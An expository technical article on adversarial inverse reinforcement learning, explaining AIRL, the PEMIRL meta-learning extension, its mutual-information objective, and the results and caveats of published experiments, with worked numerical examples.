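# Inferring a reward for a new task from one demonstration: adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with a task variable

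## Learning a reward from demonstrations by adversarial training

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical score for how well a task is going, from recordings of an expert doing the task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that good rewards are hard to write by hand, even for a task as simple as using a camera to put a peg in a hole. Much of the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning is that many people can demonstrate a task instead.

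Most methods learn each task from scratch and need many demonstrations. Two methods from 2019, PEMIRL and SMILe, instead train on demonstrations of many related tasks and then take a single demonstration of a new one. A system that does well on the new task may have inferred its reward, recognised it as similar to tasks in the training data, or only copied the demonstrated behaviour. Both methods extend an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning that was built for one task at a time. Even in that single-task form, there is a question of whether the system has learned the reward or only copied the behaviour.

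### States, actions, rewards and policies

In a simple example, a point on a square floor has to reach a goal on the far side of a barrier. The *state* s is the point's position, and an *action* a is a push in some direction. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, so they also determine that a push into the barrier doesn't move the point. The *reward* r(s, a) scores each step, for instance as minus the distance to the goal. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory* τ, a sequence of states and actions. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with a discount that makes later rewards count less.

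A demonstration is a trajectory from an expert. The expert can be a person or a program. In the main experiments on these methods, it is a program that the experimenters trained on the true reward, which they then hid from the learner.

### Why not copy the actions?

The most direct way to use a demonstration is behavioural cloning, which does not learn a reward. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Its known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the policy into states that the recordings do not cover, where another mistake is more likely. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes how the run can end in a catastrophic error far from anything in the training data.

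Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of error at each step, earns one point per step while on course, and never recovers from an error. On average, it loses about half a point over 10 steps and about 37 points over 100 steps. Making the task ten times longer increases the loss roughly seventyfold, which is not far from the quadratic growth in the classic worst-case analysis.

How serious this is depends on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the error of cloning with the logarithmic loss need not depend on the length of the task, provided that the range of the total reward stays fixed and the class of policies is not too complex. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that with continuous actions, which are common in robotics, a smooth, deterministic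 imitator can have an execution error exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the expert's data. Their result covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning. Policies that commit to several actions at once, or that use diffusion models to generate actions, did better in their simulations. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial methods, because they run the policy in the environment during training. This gives the policy feedback in the states that its own mistakes lead to, but it requires a lot of practice.

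Compounding error is therefore mainly a reason to clone carefully. A better reason to learn a reward is that the environment can change. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this in a small maze in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced AIRL. During training, a point agent had to pass a wall on the left. For the test, they moved the wall so that the agent could pass only on the right. A policy that reproduces the old actions runs into the wall. A reward that is high at the goal, whatever the route, is still correct, and a new policy trained on it can find the new route, though it has to practise in the changed maze. Ng and Russell had this in mind when they called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

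### The maximum entropy model

Demonstrations never single out one reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any recording perfectly and is useless. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a probabilistic way to choose. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrations on a set of measured features, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preferences. For deterministic dynamics this gives

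p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory and Z, the normalising constant or *partition function*, is the sum of exp(R) over every feasible trajectory. Two routes with equal reward are equally probable, and a better route is exponentially more probable than a worse one. If a driver has three routes with total rewards of −4, −4 and −6, the model gives them probabilities of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. An expert who sometimes takes the poor route does not break the model, which matters because people are seldom optimal.

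Learning then means choosing the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. Each update raises the reward along demonstrated trajectories and lowers it along trajectories that are probable under the current model. The updates stop when these two effects cancel.

Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. With four possible moves and 20 steps, there are more than a trillion. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the path and computes the sum state by state. They fitted the model to GPS records of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that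 always picks the fastest route. But dynamic programming needs a finite list of states and known dynamics, and neither is available for a robot arm. Z also changes whenever the reward does. Gleave and Toyer note that computing it is equivalent to solving an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem, in which the policy is rewarded for randomness as well as for doing the task. A naive implementation would therefore have to train a policy fully after every small adjustment to the reward.

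The formula also needs care when transitions are random. In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, a shortcut leads half the time to a state worth 1 and half the time to one worth −100. Simply multiplying the transition probabilities into the formula treats the agent as if it could choose the good outcome for a fixed penalty of log 2, about 0.69, so the model can predict that a sensible agent takes the shortcut. A later version based on *causal* entropy fixes this, but the main theorems about AIRL assume deterministic dynamics.

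### How AIRL works

The method used to avoid computing Z came from image generation. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample is real data. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is the density of the real data at the given sample and q is the density of the generator's distribution there.

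Finn and colleagues observed that q can be computed when the generator is a policy, so they used its known value in the discriminator and replaced p with exp(R)/Z. They proved that training this discriminator follows the same gradient as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and that the value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is a sampling estimate of the true normalising constant. The policy supplies the samples, and it can be trained for just a few steps after each change in the reward instead of solving the whole problem each time.

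Their discriminator judged whole trajectories, and in practice that worked badly. When Fu and colleagues tried it on a simulated four-legged "ant", it scored 460.6, against 1,238.6 for their own version, which judges one step at a time. The AIRL discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

Here f is a neural network that serves as the reward, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action. Only f has parameters to learn in this expression. Starting from a set of expert trajectories, training repeats four steps:

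1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D rises on the expert's steps and falls on the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reward in step 3 is simpler than it looks. Since 1 − D equals π/(exp(f) + π), the ratio D/(1 − D) is exp(f)/π, and its logarithm is

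log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π.

The policy's reward is therefore f plus a bonus of −log π, which is larger for actions the policy rarely takes. The bonus averaged over the policy's actions is its entropy, so step 4 trains the policy on exactly the objective in the maximum entropy model.

If f = 0 for some action in a state and the policy takes that action with probability 0.25, then D = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the policy's reward is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, about 1.39. Subtracting the log probability from f gives the same result, since 0 − log 0.25 = log 4. The discriminator would settle at f = 0, or exp(f) = 1, if the expert always took this action in this state and the expert and policy visited the state equally often. The reward favours the action, so training makes the policy take it more often. The reward falls to log 2, about 0.69, when the probability reaches 0.5, and to zero when it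 reaches 1, where D is 0.5 and the policy matches the expert.

If training reaches its optimum, the policy equals the expert's policy π_E, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step, and f equals log π_E. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a close relative of AIRL, uses an ordinary discriminator with no π inside it. GAIL's discriminator also ends at 0.5 everywhere, and then nothing in it can serve as a reward. In AIRL, the known π accounts for part of the discriminator's output, so f still contains information about the expert's policy.

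The learned f is not yet a suitable reward for other environments, because it is the logarithm of the expert's policy. It scores each action by how likely the expert was to take it in the training environment, where the best action depended on the position of the walls. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a second term that absorbs the influence of the dynamics. Under fairly strict conditions, the first term equals the true reward up to a constant.

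### What the single-task tests could tell apart

AIRL and GAIL performed about equally on ordinary imitation tests, with 50 demonstrations per task and no change in the environment. GAIL scored 1,358.7 on the ant and AIRL scored 1,238.6, while on a running "half-cheetah" GAIL scored 1,642.8 and AIRL scored 1,839.8. Only AIRL recovers a reward, so a good return in the training environment is evidence of good imitation but not of a recovered reward.

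The difference appeared when Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two of the ant's front legs, so that its old gait no longer worked. GAIL's policy, nearly optimal on the intact ant, scored −58.8. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and crawl on the two hind legs, and scored 130.3. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward transferred only in part. With the unsplit reward, which may also depend on the action, AIRL's ant did not move forward. The two AIRL runs used the same algorithm and differed only in the form of the reward, so they are the paper's clearest evidence that the form matters.

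Even when a fresh policy performs well, the learned reward may be wrong. Gleave and Toyer cite Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues, who found that a constant positive reward for every step is enough to produce competent-looking hopping in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. Some network designs force the learned reward to be positive throughout, so an algorithm that uses one can appear to solve such a task whatever it has learned. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on episodes of fixed length.

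Training is also not guaranteed to reach the optimum that the theory describes. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) lists instability and mode collapse, in which the policy settles on a few of the behaviours in the data, as problems that GAIL and AIRL inherit from adversarial training. Even so, *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), which proposes a non-adversarial alternative, describes adversarial methods as predominant and names AIRL's variants among the key examples.

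### From one task to a family of tasks

Collecting fifty demonstrations for every goal position on a floor would take a lot of work. Meta-learning is meant to reduce the data needed for a new task by first training a system on many tasks of the same kind, which share a common structure. The training demonstrations come from the *meta-training tasks*, and the experimenters then test the system on new tasks, called *held-out tasks*.

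*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) introduced PEMIRL for tasks that share the same states, actions and dynamics but differ in a task variable m. Both the reward r(s, a, m) and the expert's policy π_E(a|s, m) depend on m, which in the maze could be the position of the goal. The learner receives demonstrations that are neither labeled with m nor grouped by task. From these it has to learn an inference network q(m|τ), which maps a demonstration τ to a distribution over m, and a conditional reward f(s, a, m). At test time it gets one demonstration of a held-out task and infers a value for m. It succeeds if f with that value of m has the same optimal policies as the new task's true reward.

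Experiments approach this demanding standard indirectly, through two tests. Policy generalization runs the trained policy with the inferred m. Reward adaptation trains a new policy on the inferred reward, usually after a change to the environment. Both are *one-shot* because they use one demonstration of the new task, but reward adaptation can require a lot of further training.

Success on held-out tasks is also weaker evidence of generalization than the term "held-out" may suggest, because the formal problem draws new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones. In the maze, a held-out goal is a spot that no training demonstration targeted, though many demonstrations targeted other spots on the same floor. A network may do well just by locating the new goal relative to familiar ones, which is useful but narrower than inferring an unfamiliar purpose from behaviour.

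### What goes wrong when AIRL pools the tasks

Without a task variable, plain AIRL trained on all the demonstrations together learns a single reward for every task. Suppose half of the demonstrations turn left at a fork, towards goal A, and half turn right, towards goal B. In the pooled data, the expert takes each turn with probability 0.5. At AIRL's optimum, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so both turns get log 0.5, about −0.69. Demonstrations of A alone would have given 0 for the left turn and a very low value for the right. Because the pooled reward is the same for both turns, a policy trained on it goes the wrong way half the time, whichever goal is meant. Showing the system a demonstration of A afterwards changes nothing, because neither f nor π has an input that depends on the demonstration.

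The pooled reward gets weaker as the number of goals grows. If the demonstrations take ten different turnings at a junction equally often, each turning gets a probability of 0.1, and the policy chooses correctly one time in ten. Behavioural cloning has a related problem. Finn and colleagues explain that a policy with too little capacity to represent several distinct choices spreads its probability over the space between them. At a fork, such a policy may steer between the left and right paths and hit a wall.

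Yu and colleagues ran this comparison by training the original AIRL on all the demonstrations and testing it on held-out tasks. In the point maze, AIRL's return was −18.15, compared with −51.39 for random behaviour and −5.21 for the expert. On an ant that had to walk forward or backward depending on the demonstration, its return was 127.61, compared with −55.65 for random behaviour and 968.80 for the expert. Yu and colleagues attributed AIRL's failures to it learning an "average" reward and policy across tasks.

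Pooled AIRL covered about 72% of the gap between the random and expert scores in the maze, but only about 18% on the ant. This is probably because an average reward preserves what the tasks share. Every maze goal requires getting round the same barrier, while the ant's forward and backward tasks have very little in common. The random and expert scores are therefore not enough to judge later results, since a method with no information about which goal is meant already closes most of the gap in the maze.

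To fix this, PEMIRL gives both f and π the inferred task variable m as an extra input. The extra input alone is not enough, because adversarial training can still produce a reward that ignores m and is the same average as before.

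## How PEMIRL makes the reward depend on a task variable

PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning) adds to AIRL an inference network q(m|τ), which infers the task variable m from a demonstration τ, and a term in the training objective that encourages the reward to depend on m. Both additions have precedents in methods that do not infer rewards.

### What the learner gets and what it must produce

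Yu and colleagues assume that each demonstration arises in two stages. A task m comes from some distribution p(m), and the expert for that task then produces a trajectory τ with probability p_E(τ|m). The learner sees only the trajectories, which follow the mixture

p_E(τ) = Σ p(m) p_E(τ|m),

with the sum running over all tasks, or an integral in its place if m is continuous. The learner doesn't know p(m) or the dynamics, and it can't ask the expert for more demonstrations. It can practise in the environment.

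All tasks share the same dynamics and the same distribution of starting states. Because the dynamics are fixed, two demonstrations can differ only because of the task, the starting state or the expert's own randomness. If the walls could differ between recordings, a detour might reflect either a wall or a preference, and the learner would have to work out which.

For a new task m′, the learner draws m̂ from q(m|τ). Success depends only on whether f(s, a, m̂) has the same optimal policies as the true reward r(s, a, m′), so m̂ need not equal m′. For example, if the true m is the goal's coordinates, q may encode them with the axes swapped or stretched, as long as f decodes them in the same way. It therefore makes little sense to judge the inference network separately from f. The learned reward f can also differ from r in any way that doesn't change the optimal policies, such as by doubling every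 reward.

### Why an extra input can go unused

In the fork example, half of the demonstrations turn left towards A and half turn right towards B. Suppose that f and π now both receive m, but q gives both kinds of demonstration the same distribution over m. For every value of m, the expert then turns left half the time, as in the pooled data, and a policy that does the same matches the expert. The discriminator settles at 0.5, f gives both turns log 0.5, and training reaches its optimum even though neither f nor π depends on m.

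If q instead already sorts the demonstrations correctly, the expert always turns left when m means A. Against a policy that still turns left half the time, the best discriminator outputs 1/(1 + 0.5), about 0.67, for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. The policy's reward is log 2 for turning left and has no lower limit for turning right, so the policy soon starts to follow m.

Both outcomes are stable, and which one training reaches depends on how informative q is. Yu and colleagues wrote that AIRL with an added task variable "could" ignore it. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which extends PEMIRL to large populations of agents, makes the stronger claim that maximising the likelihood alone would make the reward independent of m. The fork example supports only Yu and colleagues' weaker claim.

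The worry comes from imitation learning. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gave GAIL's policy an extra input c, a code sampled at random before each run, to separate the different styles in a mixed set of demonstrations. The discriminator takes states and actions as input, but not c. A policy can therefore ignore c and reproduce the whole mixture of styles under every code, and the discriminator cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. To prevent this, *InfoGAIL* added a second network, Q, which predicts c from the policy's behaviour. The policy gets a higher reward when Q predicts c correctly, so it is rewarded for behaving differently under different codes. This technique comes from *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016), which used it on generated images to separate, among other things, the style of a handwritten digit from its shape.

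Li and colleagues tested it on a point moving in a plane, with unlabelled demonstrations of three different circular paths and a code with three values. GAIL's policy moved in circles but did not separate the three patterns. With the extra term, each value of the code produced its own pattern. The policy trained by behavioural cloning drifted away from the demonstrated paths.

PEMIRL needs the device less than InfoGAIL does, because its discriminator receives m, but its problem is otherwise harder. InfoGAIL samples its codes from a distribution that the programmer chooses in advance, and its Q network only has to process runs that the policy itself produced. PEMIRL has to infer a value of m for every expert demonstration before it can train anything on that value. It must also produce a usable reward, which InfoGAIL is not designed to do.

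### Where the inference network comes from

The inference network follows PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) for ordinary reinforcement learning across many tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls PEARL a landmark and a frequent benchmark for later methods. A PEARL agent has no demonstrations, so it must try things in a new task and work out which task it is in from the rewards it receives.

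PEARL's network takes individual steps as input, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward received. It turns each step into a Gaussian distribution over the task variable and multiplies these Gaussians together, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. The resulting distribution narrows as more steps are added. For example, multiplying four Gaussians of equal width gives a Gaussian half as wide. The agent samples a value from the distribution, acts for a whole episode as if that value were correct, and then updates the distribution with the steps from that episode.

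Like PEARL, PEMIRL uses a network that outputs a distribution over tasks, but its network receives less information because a demonstration contains states and actions without rewards. In PEARL, rewards indicate fairly directly whether the agent is near the goal, whereas PEMIRL has to infer the goal from where the expert went, assuming that the expert acted competently. PEMIRL also can't test a guess with a second attempt, since it uses a single demonstration.

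PEMIRL also needs a different training signal for q. Rakelly and colleagues train q with gradients from a critic, a network that predicts future reward, but PEMIRL has no true reward from which to train one. Rakelly and colleagues also penalise q for differing from a standard Gaussian, which limits how much information the task variable can hold about the experience it is inferred from and so reduces overfitting to the training tasks.

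PEMIRL's extra term increases how much information about m is in the behaviour that the reward produces, whereas PEARL limits how much information the network extracts from the data it reads. PEMIRL has no such limit, so nothing in its objective stops q from encoding an incidental habit of the expert, such as a slow start, together with the goal.

### Deriving the objective

Let F(τ, m) be the total of f(s, a, m) along a trajectory. With deterministic dynamics, the maximum entropy model turns the conditional reward into a distribution over trajectories for each task,

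p_f(τ|m) = exp(F(τ, m)) / Z(m).

If f really depends on m, these distributions differ from task to task, and an observer who sees a run can learn something about the m behind it. *Mutual information* measures how much:

I(m; τ) = E[log p_f(m|τ) − log p(m)].

The expectation E averages over tasks drawn from p(m) and runs drawn from p_f(τ|m). The posterior p_f(m|τ) is the probability of m after seeing the run, and it follows from p_f(τ|m) and p(m) by Bayes' rule. Mutual information is thus the average gain in the log probability of the correct m from seeing the run, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero if f does not use m, and for a finite set of tasks it can't exceed the entropy H(m), the uncertainty about the task before seeing the run.

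Yu and colleagues seek to maximize this quantity subject to two conditions, both stated with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log p − log q under p, and it equals zero only when p and q are the same.

- *The reward explains the demonstrations:* E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m))] = 0. For each task, the runs that the reward implies have the same distribution as the expert's.
- *The inference network reads runs correctly:* E[KL(p_f(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ))] = 0. Its output agrees with the posterior that the reward implies.

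A common way to handle such conditions is to add them to the objective as penalties, with weights called Lagrange multipliers. This gives the problem of minimising

−I(m; τ) + α E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m))] + β E[KL(p_f(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ))].

The difficult part is the posterior p_f(m|τ), which would require Z(m) for every task. It disappears when both multipliers equal 1. Written out, −I is the average of log p(m) − log p_f(m|τ), and the penalty on the inference network is the average of log p_f(m|τ) − log q(m|τ) over the same tasks and runs. Their sum is

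E[log p(m)] − E[log q(m|τ)].

Since log p(m) depends on neither f nor q, it can go too. After a change of sign, what remains is to maximise

−E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m))] + E[log q(m|τ)].

The left-hand part is maximum likelihood, because reducing this divergence makes the demonstrations more probable under the reward. AIRL's adversarial training handles this part, with m as an added input to the discriminator and the policy. The right-hand part is the mutual information term. It is evaluated by picking a value of m, generating a run under the reward for that value, and checking how much probability q assigns to that value given the run. The term rises if q predicts m from runs more accurately. It also rises if f changes so that runs under different values of m differ more, and this second effect ties the reward to the task variable.

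Strictly speaking, the term measures mutual information only from below. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reused PEMIRL's objective to train controllers for chemical reactors with two operating modes, and they wrote this step out in full:

I(m; τ) = H(m) + E[log q(m|τ)] + E[KL(p_f(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ))].

A divergence is never negative, so H(m) + E[log q(m|τ)] can't be larger than the true mutual information. A poor inference network makes the estimate too low.

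Yu and colleagues set both multipliers to 1 for convenience, citing *The Information Autoencoding Family* (2018). In that paper, Zhao, Song and Ermon showed that InfoGAN and many other training objectives have this same form with fixed multipliers. But they also warned that fixed multipliers do not in general guarantee that the conditions hold, and they proposed adjusting the multipliers during training. PEMIRL keeps them fixed, so it can in principle match the demonstrations less closely to make m easier to infer.

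In their experiments, Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by multiplying the mutual information term by 0.1. This is the same as setting α to 10 and leaving β at 1, which puts ten times as much weight on matching the expert. Their appendix describes the scaling as a change in β, which is not quite right because the posterior cancels only when β equals 1.

### Two tasks in numbers

Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, A and B. Before seeing a run, an observer gives the correct task a probability of 0.5, and the entropy H(m) is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

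If the reward ignores m, runs for A and runs for B have the same distribution. The posterior then stays at 0.5 after seeing a run, and the mutual information is log 0.5 + log 2 = 0. If q always assigns probability 1 to the correct task, the average of log q is log 1 = 0 and the mutual information is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, the maximum for two tasks.

Now suppose q always gives the correct task a probability of 0.9. The average of log q is log 0.9, about −0.105, so the lower bound is 0.693 − 0.105 = 0.588 nats. The true value is 0.693, because q can only favour the correct task every time if each run identifies its task. The bound is lower because q gives the correct task a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, and training q further would close the gap without changing the reward.

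If q picks the right task only 90% of the time, and always gives probability 0.9 to its pick and 0.1 to the other task, the average of log q is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, about −0.325, and the lower bound on the mutual information is only 0.368 nats. If q is just as accurate but gives its pick 0.99, the bound drops to 0.224 nats, because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes.

These calculations assume that the two tasks are equally likely, but PEMIRL has no access to p(m). During training it instead gets values of m by applying q to the expert's demonstrations, which Yu and colleagues justify only once training has reached its optimum. Before then, q could label every demonstration A with complete certainty. Every run would then take place under the label A, q would identify the label correctly each time, and the average of log q would reach its maximum of zero. But the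 label would carry no information, because the entropy H(m), which the derivation treated as a constant, would also have fallen to zero. A high average of log q is therefore good evidence of an informative label only if the inferred values of m still vary between demonstrations.

There is some sign of this problem in practice. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) ran the original PEMIRL code on records of ship voyages in the Canadian Arctic and found that the variance of the inferred task variable collapsed during training. They did not establish why.

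### Does PEMIRL need the term?

A conference reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper doubted that it did. The reviewer argued that the discriminator can distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations more easily if it uses m, and that the policy must then use m too. This is what happens at the fork when q sorts the demonstrations correctly. The reviewer added that, without the term, gradients from the adversarial training would have to flow back into q, so that q learned to produce values of m that help the discriminator and the policy. That might well move training out of the uninformative case too, since even a slight dependence of f on m would then favour a q that tells the demonstrations apart.

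Yu and colleagues tested the mutual information term with an ablation, which removes one component of a method to see what it contributes. They used the maze with the moved wall, where a policy trained from scratch has to learn a new route from the inferred reward. The return was −14.13 with the full objective and −39.24 without the term, a difference many times larger than the reported spreads of 1.21 and 3.48. The expert's return was −5.37. For this system in this maze, removing the term made the learned reward much worse.

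It is less clear why the ablated version scored so low. If its reward had become an average over tasks, it should have scored about the same as plain AIRL, which got −29.07 in the same maze. Instead, it did about 10 points worse. The two experiments are only roughly comparable, since full PEMIRL scored −9.04 in one and −14.13 in the other, but the gap suggests that ignoring m was not the only problem. Yu and colleagues reported only the returns and did not measure how strongly the ablated reward depended on m.

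The ablation's bad result may come from the training procedure. In the published algorithm, only the mutual information term updates q, so removing it also stops q from learning unless gradients reach q by another path, such as the one the reviewer proposed. The paper does not describe any such change for the ablation. Yu and colleagues normally pretrained q on an imitation task. If they also did so for the ablation, m was informative from the beginning and, by the reviewer's argument, the learned reward should have been decent, so the bad result counts against that argument. If q instead kept its random initial weights, the ablation has little bearing on the reviewer's proposal. Either way, a result from one maze is weak support for a claim about the method in general.

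### A recognisable task can have the wrong reward

The mutual information term helps to distinguish the tasks, but it does not depend on the true reward. Suppose a learned reward makes the point move a short way to the left when m means A, or to the right when m means B, and then stop. Every run identifies its task, so the mutual information is at its maximum of 0.693 nats, but no run reaches a goal. Only the likelihood part of the objective penalizes this reward, because the expert's demonstrations continue to the goal.

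In the Arctic study, the reward depended on m but was no better for it. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues treated each of 202 cargo ships and tankers as a separate task and inferred m, here a list of eight numbers, from three of the ship's voyages. They compared their own version of PEMIRL with a version of AIRL that had the same network design and training budget but no m. Changing m alone moved PEMIRL's reward about 60% as much as changing the state and action did. However, the actions taken by ships outside the training data were 16.5% less likely under PEMIRL than under AIRL. Much of the information in m repeated facts about the ship that the state already contained.

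The ships may have had no hidden differences for m to find. To test this, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues simulated ships with two styles, each favoring different compass directions. Knowing a ship's true style would have improved predictions by up to 0.133 nats per decision. But PEMIRL's m did not capture the style, and a classifier given m predicted it no better than chance. Raising the weight on the mutual information term from 0.01 to 0.1 improved PEMIRL's predictions by about 0.06 nats, but they were still worse than AIRL's.

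This was a single training run with ten test ships. The researchers had altered the term to keep training stable, because in their setting it multiplied log q by a total reward that could grow without limit. The failure may therefore be partly due to their changes or to the low weight. Still, it shows that a system trained with the term can miss a difference between tasks that the experimenters know exists.

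## How PEMIRL is trained and then used on a new task

PEMIRL's objective contains an average over runs drawn from p_f(τ|m), the distribution that the conditional reward defines. Sampling from it directly would require the normalising constant Z(m). Yu and colleagues proved two lemmas that allow runs of the policy to replace these samples. Both lemmas assume a fully trained policy, which the training procedure only approximates.

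### Why the policy can supply the samples

By Lemma 1, if the dynamics are deterministic and a policy π(a|s, m) is trained to optimality on the AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D), with m as an extra input, then the policy's trajectories follow p_f(τ|m) exactly.

To see why, recall that the AIRL reward equals f − log π. The policy therefore maximises

J = E[F(τ, m) − log π(τ|m)],

where F(τ, m) is the total of f along the run and log π(τ|m) is the total of log π(a|s, m). With deterministic dynamics and a given starting state, the actions fix the whole run, so π(τ|m) is also the probability of the run. Since F(τ, m) = log p_f(τ|m) + log Z(m), it follows that

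J = log Z(m) − KL(π(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m)).

The policy does not affect Z(m), so the best policy is the one that makes the divergence zero. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), a tutorial that Yu's team cite in their proof, gives a formula for this policy. The result holds for each starting state separately, because the policy determines the actions but not the starting state.

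Suppose that for m = A, going left at the fork earns a total of 0 and going right earns −2. Then p_f gives the left run a probability of 0.88 and the right run 0.12. A policy that always goes left has J = 0, and one that splits evenly has J = −0.31. The policy that goes left 88% of the time has J = 0.13, the highest possible value.

When transitions are random, the trained policy no longer matches p_f. In Ziebart's example, the formula for p_f gives the risky shortcut a value of about 0.31, close to its good outcome of 1. Reinforcement learning uses the average of the two outcomes, −49.5, so a fully trained policy avoids runs that may be common under p_f. A little randomness may be harmless in practice, since PEMIRL still beat an imitation baseline when Yu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm to movements in a maze of 60 by 100 cm.

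### The gradient for the reward

Training q on the mutual information term, the average of log q(m|τ), is simple. PEMIRL runs the policy under a known m, then adjusts q to give that m a higher probability.

Training f is harder because log q(m|τ) does not contain f. The reward affects the term only by determining which runs are common. Policy samples can estimate the average, but if they replace p_f before differentiation, f disappears from the expression and the derivative is zero, so the effect of f on the average is lost.

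In Lemma 2, Yu and colleagues therefore differentiate first and substitute the policy's runs afterwards. Write ∇ for the derivative with respect to the parameters of f. Then

∇ log p_f(τ|m) = ∇F(τ, m) − E[∇F(τ′, m)],

where the second part comes from log Z(m) and averages over other runs τ′ under the same m. The gradient of the mutual information term is

E[log q(m|τ) × (∇F(τ, m) − E[∇F(τ′, m)])].

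This is an ordinary average over runs, so a fully trained policy can supply both τ and τ′. The update raises the reward of runs from which q identifies the correct m unusually well, and lowers it for the others.

At the fork, suppose q gives A a probability of 0.9 after a left run and 0.1 after a right run. The gradient for the left run's total reward is 0.88 × 0.12 × (log 0.9 − log 0.1), about 0.23, and for the right run it is −0.23. The update therefore raises the reward for going left and lowers the reward for going right when m means A. If q gives A a probability of 0.5 after either run, the gradient is zero. If the policy ignores m, its runs contain no information about m for q to learn. The mutual information term can strengthen a link between m and behaviour, but it cannot create one without some initial difference, even if that difference comes only from the random starting weights.

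An undertrained policy distorts the estimate. If it goes left only 60% of the time, the estimate at the fork is 0.53 instead of 0.23, so the update has the right direction but is more than twice as large as it should be. With many possible runs, the direction can also be wrong. Fu and colleagues showed that the discriminator's own gradient contains weights that compensate for actions the policy takes too often or too rarely, but not for states it visits too often or too rarely. The estimate in Lemma 2 has no such weights.

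Yu and colleagues trained the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They updated the reward in the same loop, so in practice the reward keeps changing and the policy is never fully trained on it.

There is also a mismatch in the entropy weight that more training would not remove. Lemma 1 requires the entropy in J to have a weight of 1. The maze experiment used that weight, but the experiments in the other three environments used 0.1. As Levine explains, a weight of α makes the optimal policy sample runs in proportion to exp(F/α). With α = 0.1, a disadvantage of 2 counts as 20, and the probability of the right-hand run at the fork drops from 12% to about one in 500 million.

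### The meta-training loop

Starting from a collection of unlabelled demonstrations, Yu and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations.
2. Apply q to the first batch and draw a value of m for each demonstration.
3. Run the policy with these values, keeping m fixed throughout each run and storing it with every state and action.
4. Update q to give a higher probability to the m behind each run.
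5. Update f with the gradient from Lemma 2.
6. Update f again through the discriminator, so that D falls on the policy's steps and rises on the expert's steps from the second batch.
7. Update the policy with TRPO.

The discriminator has no parameters apart from those of f, so steps 5 and 6 train the same network, and their updates can conflict. In step 7, the published pseudocode gives the policy's reward as log D alone. This is probably an abbreviation, since Lemma 1 requires log D − log(1 − D).

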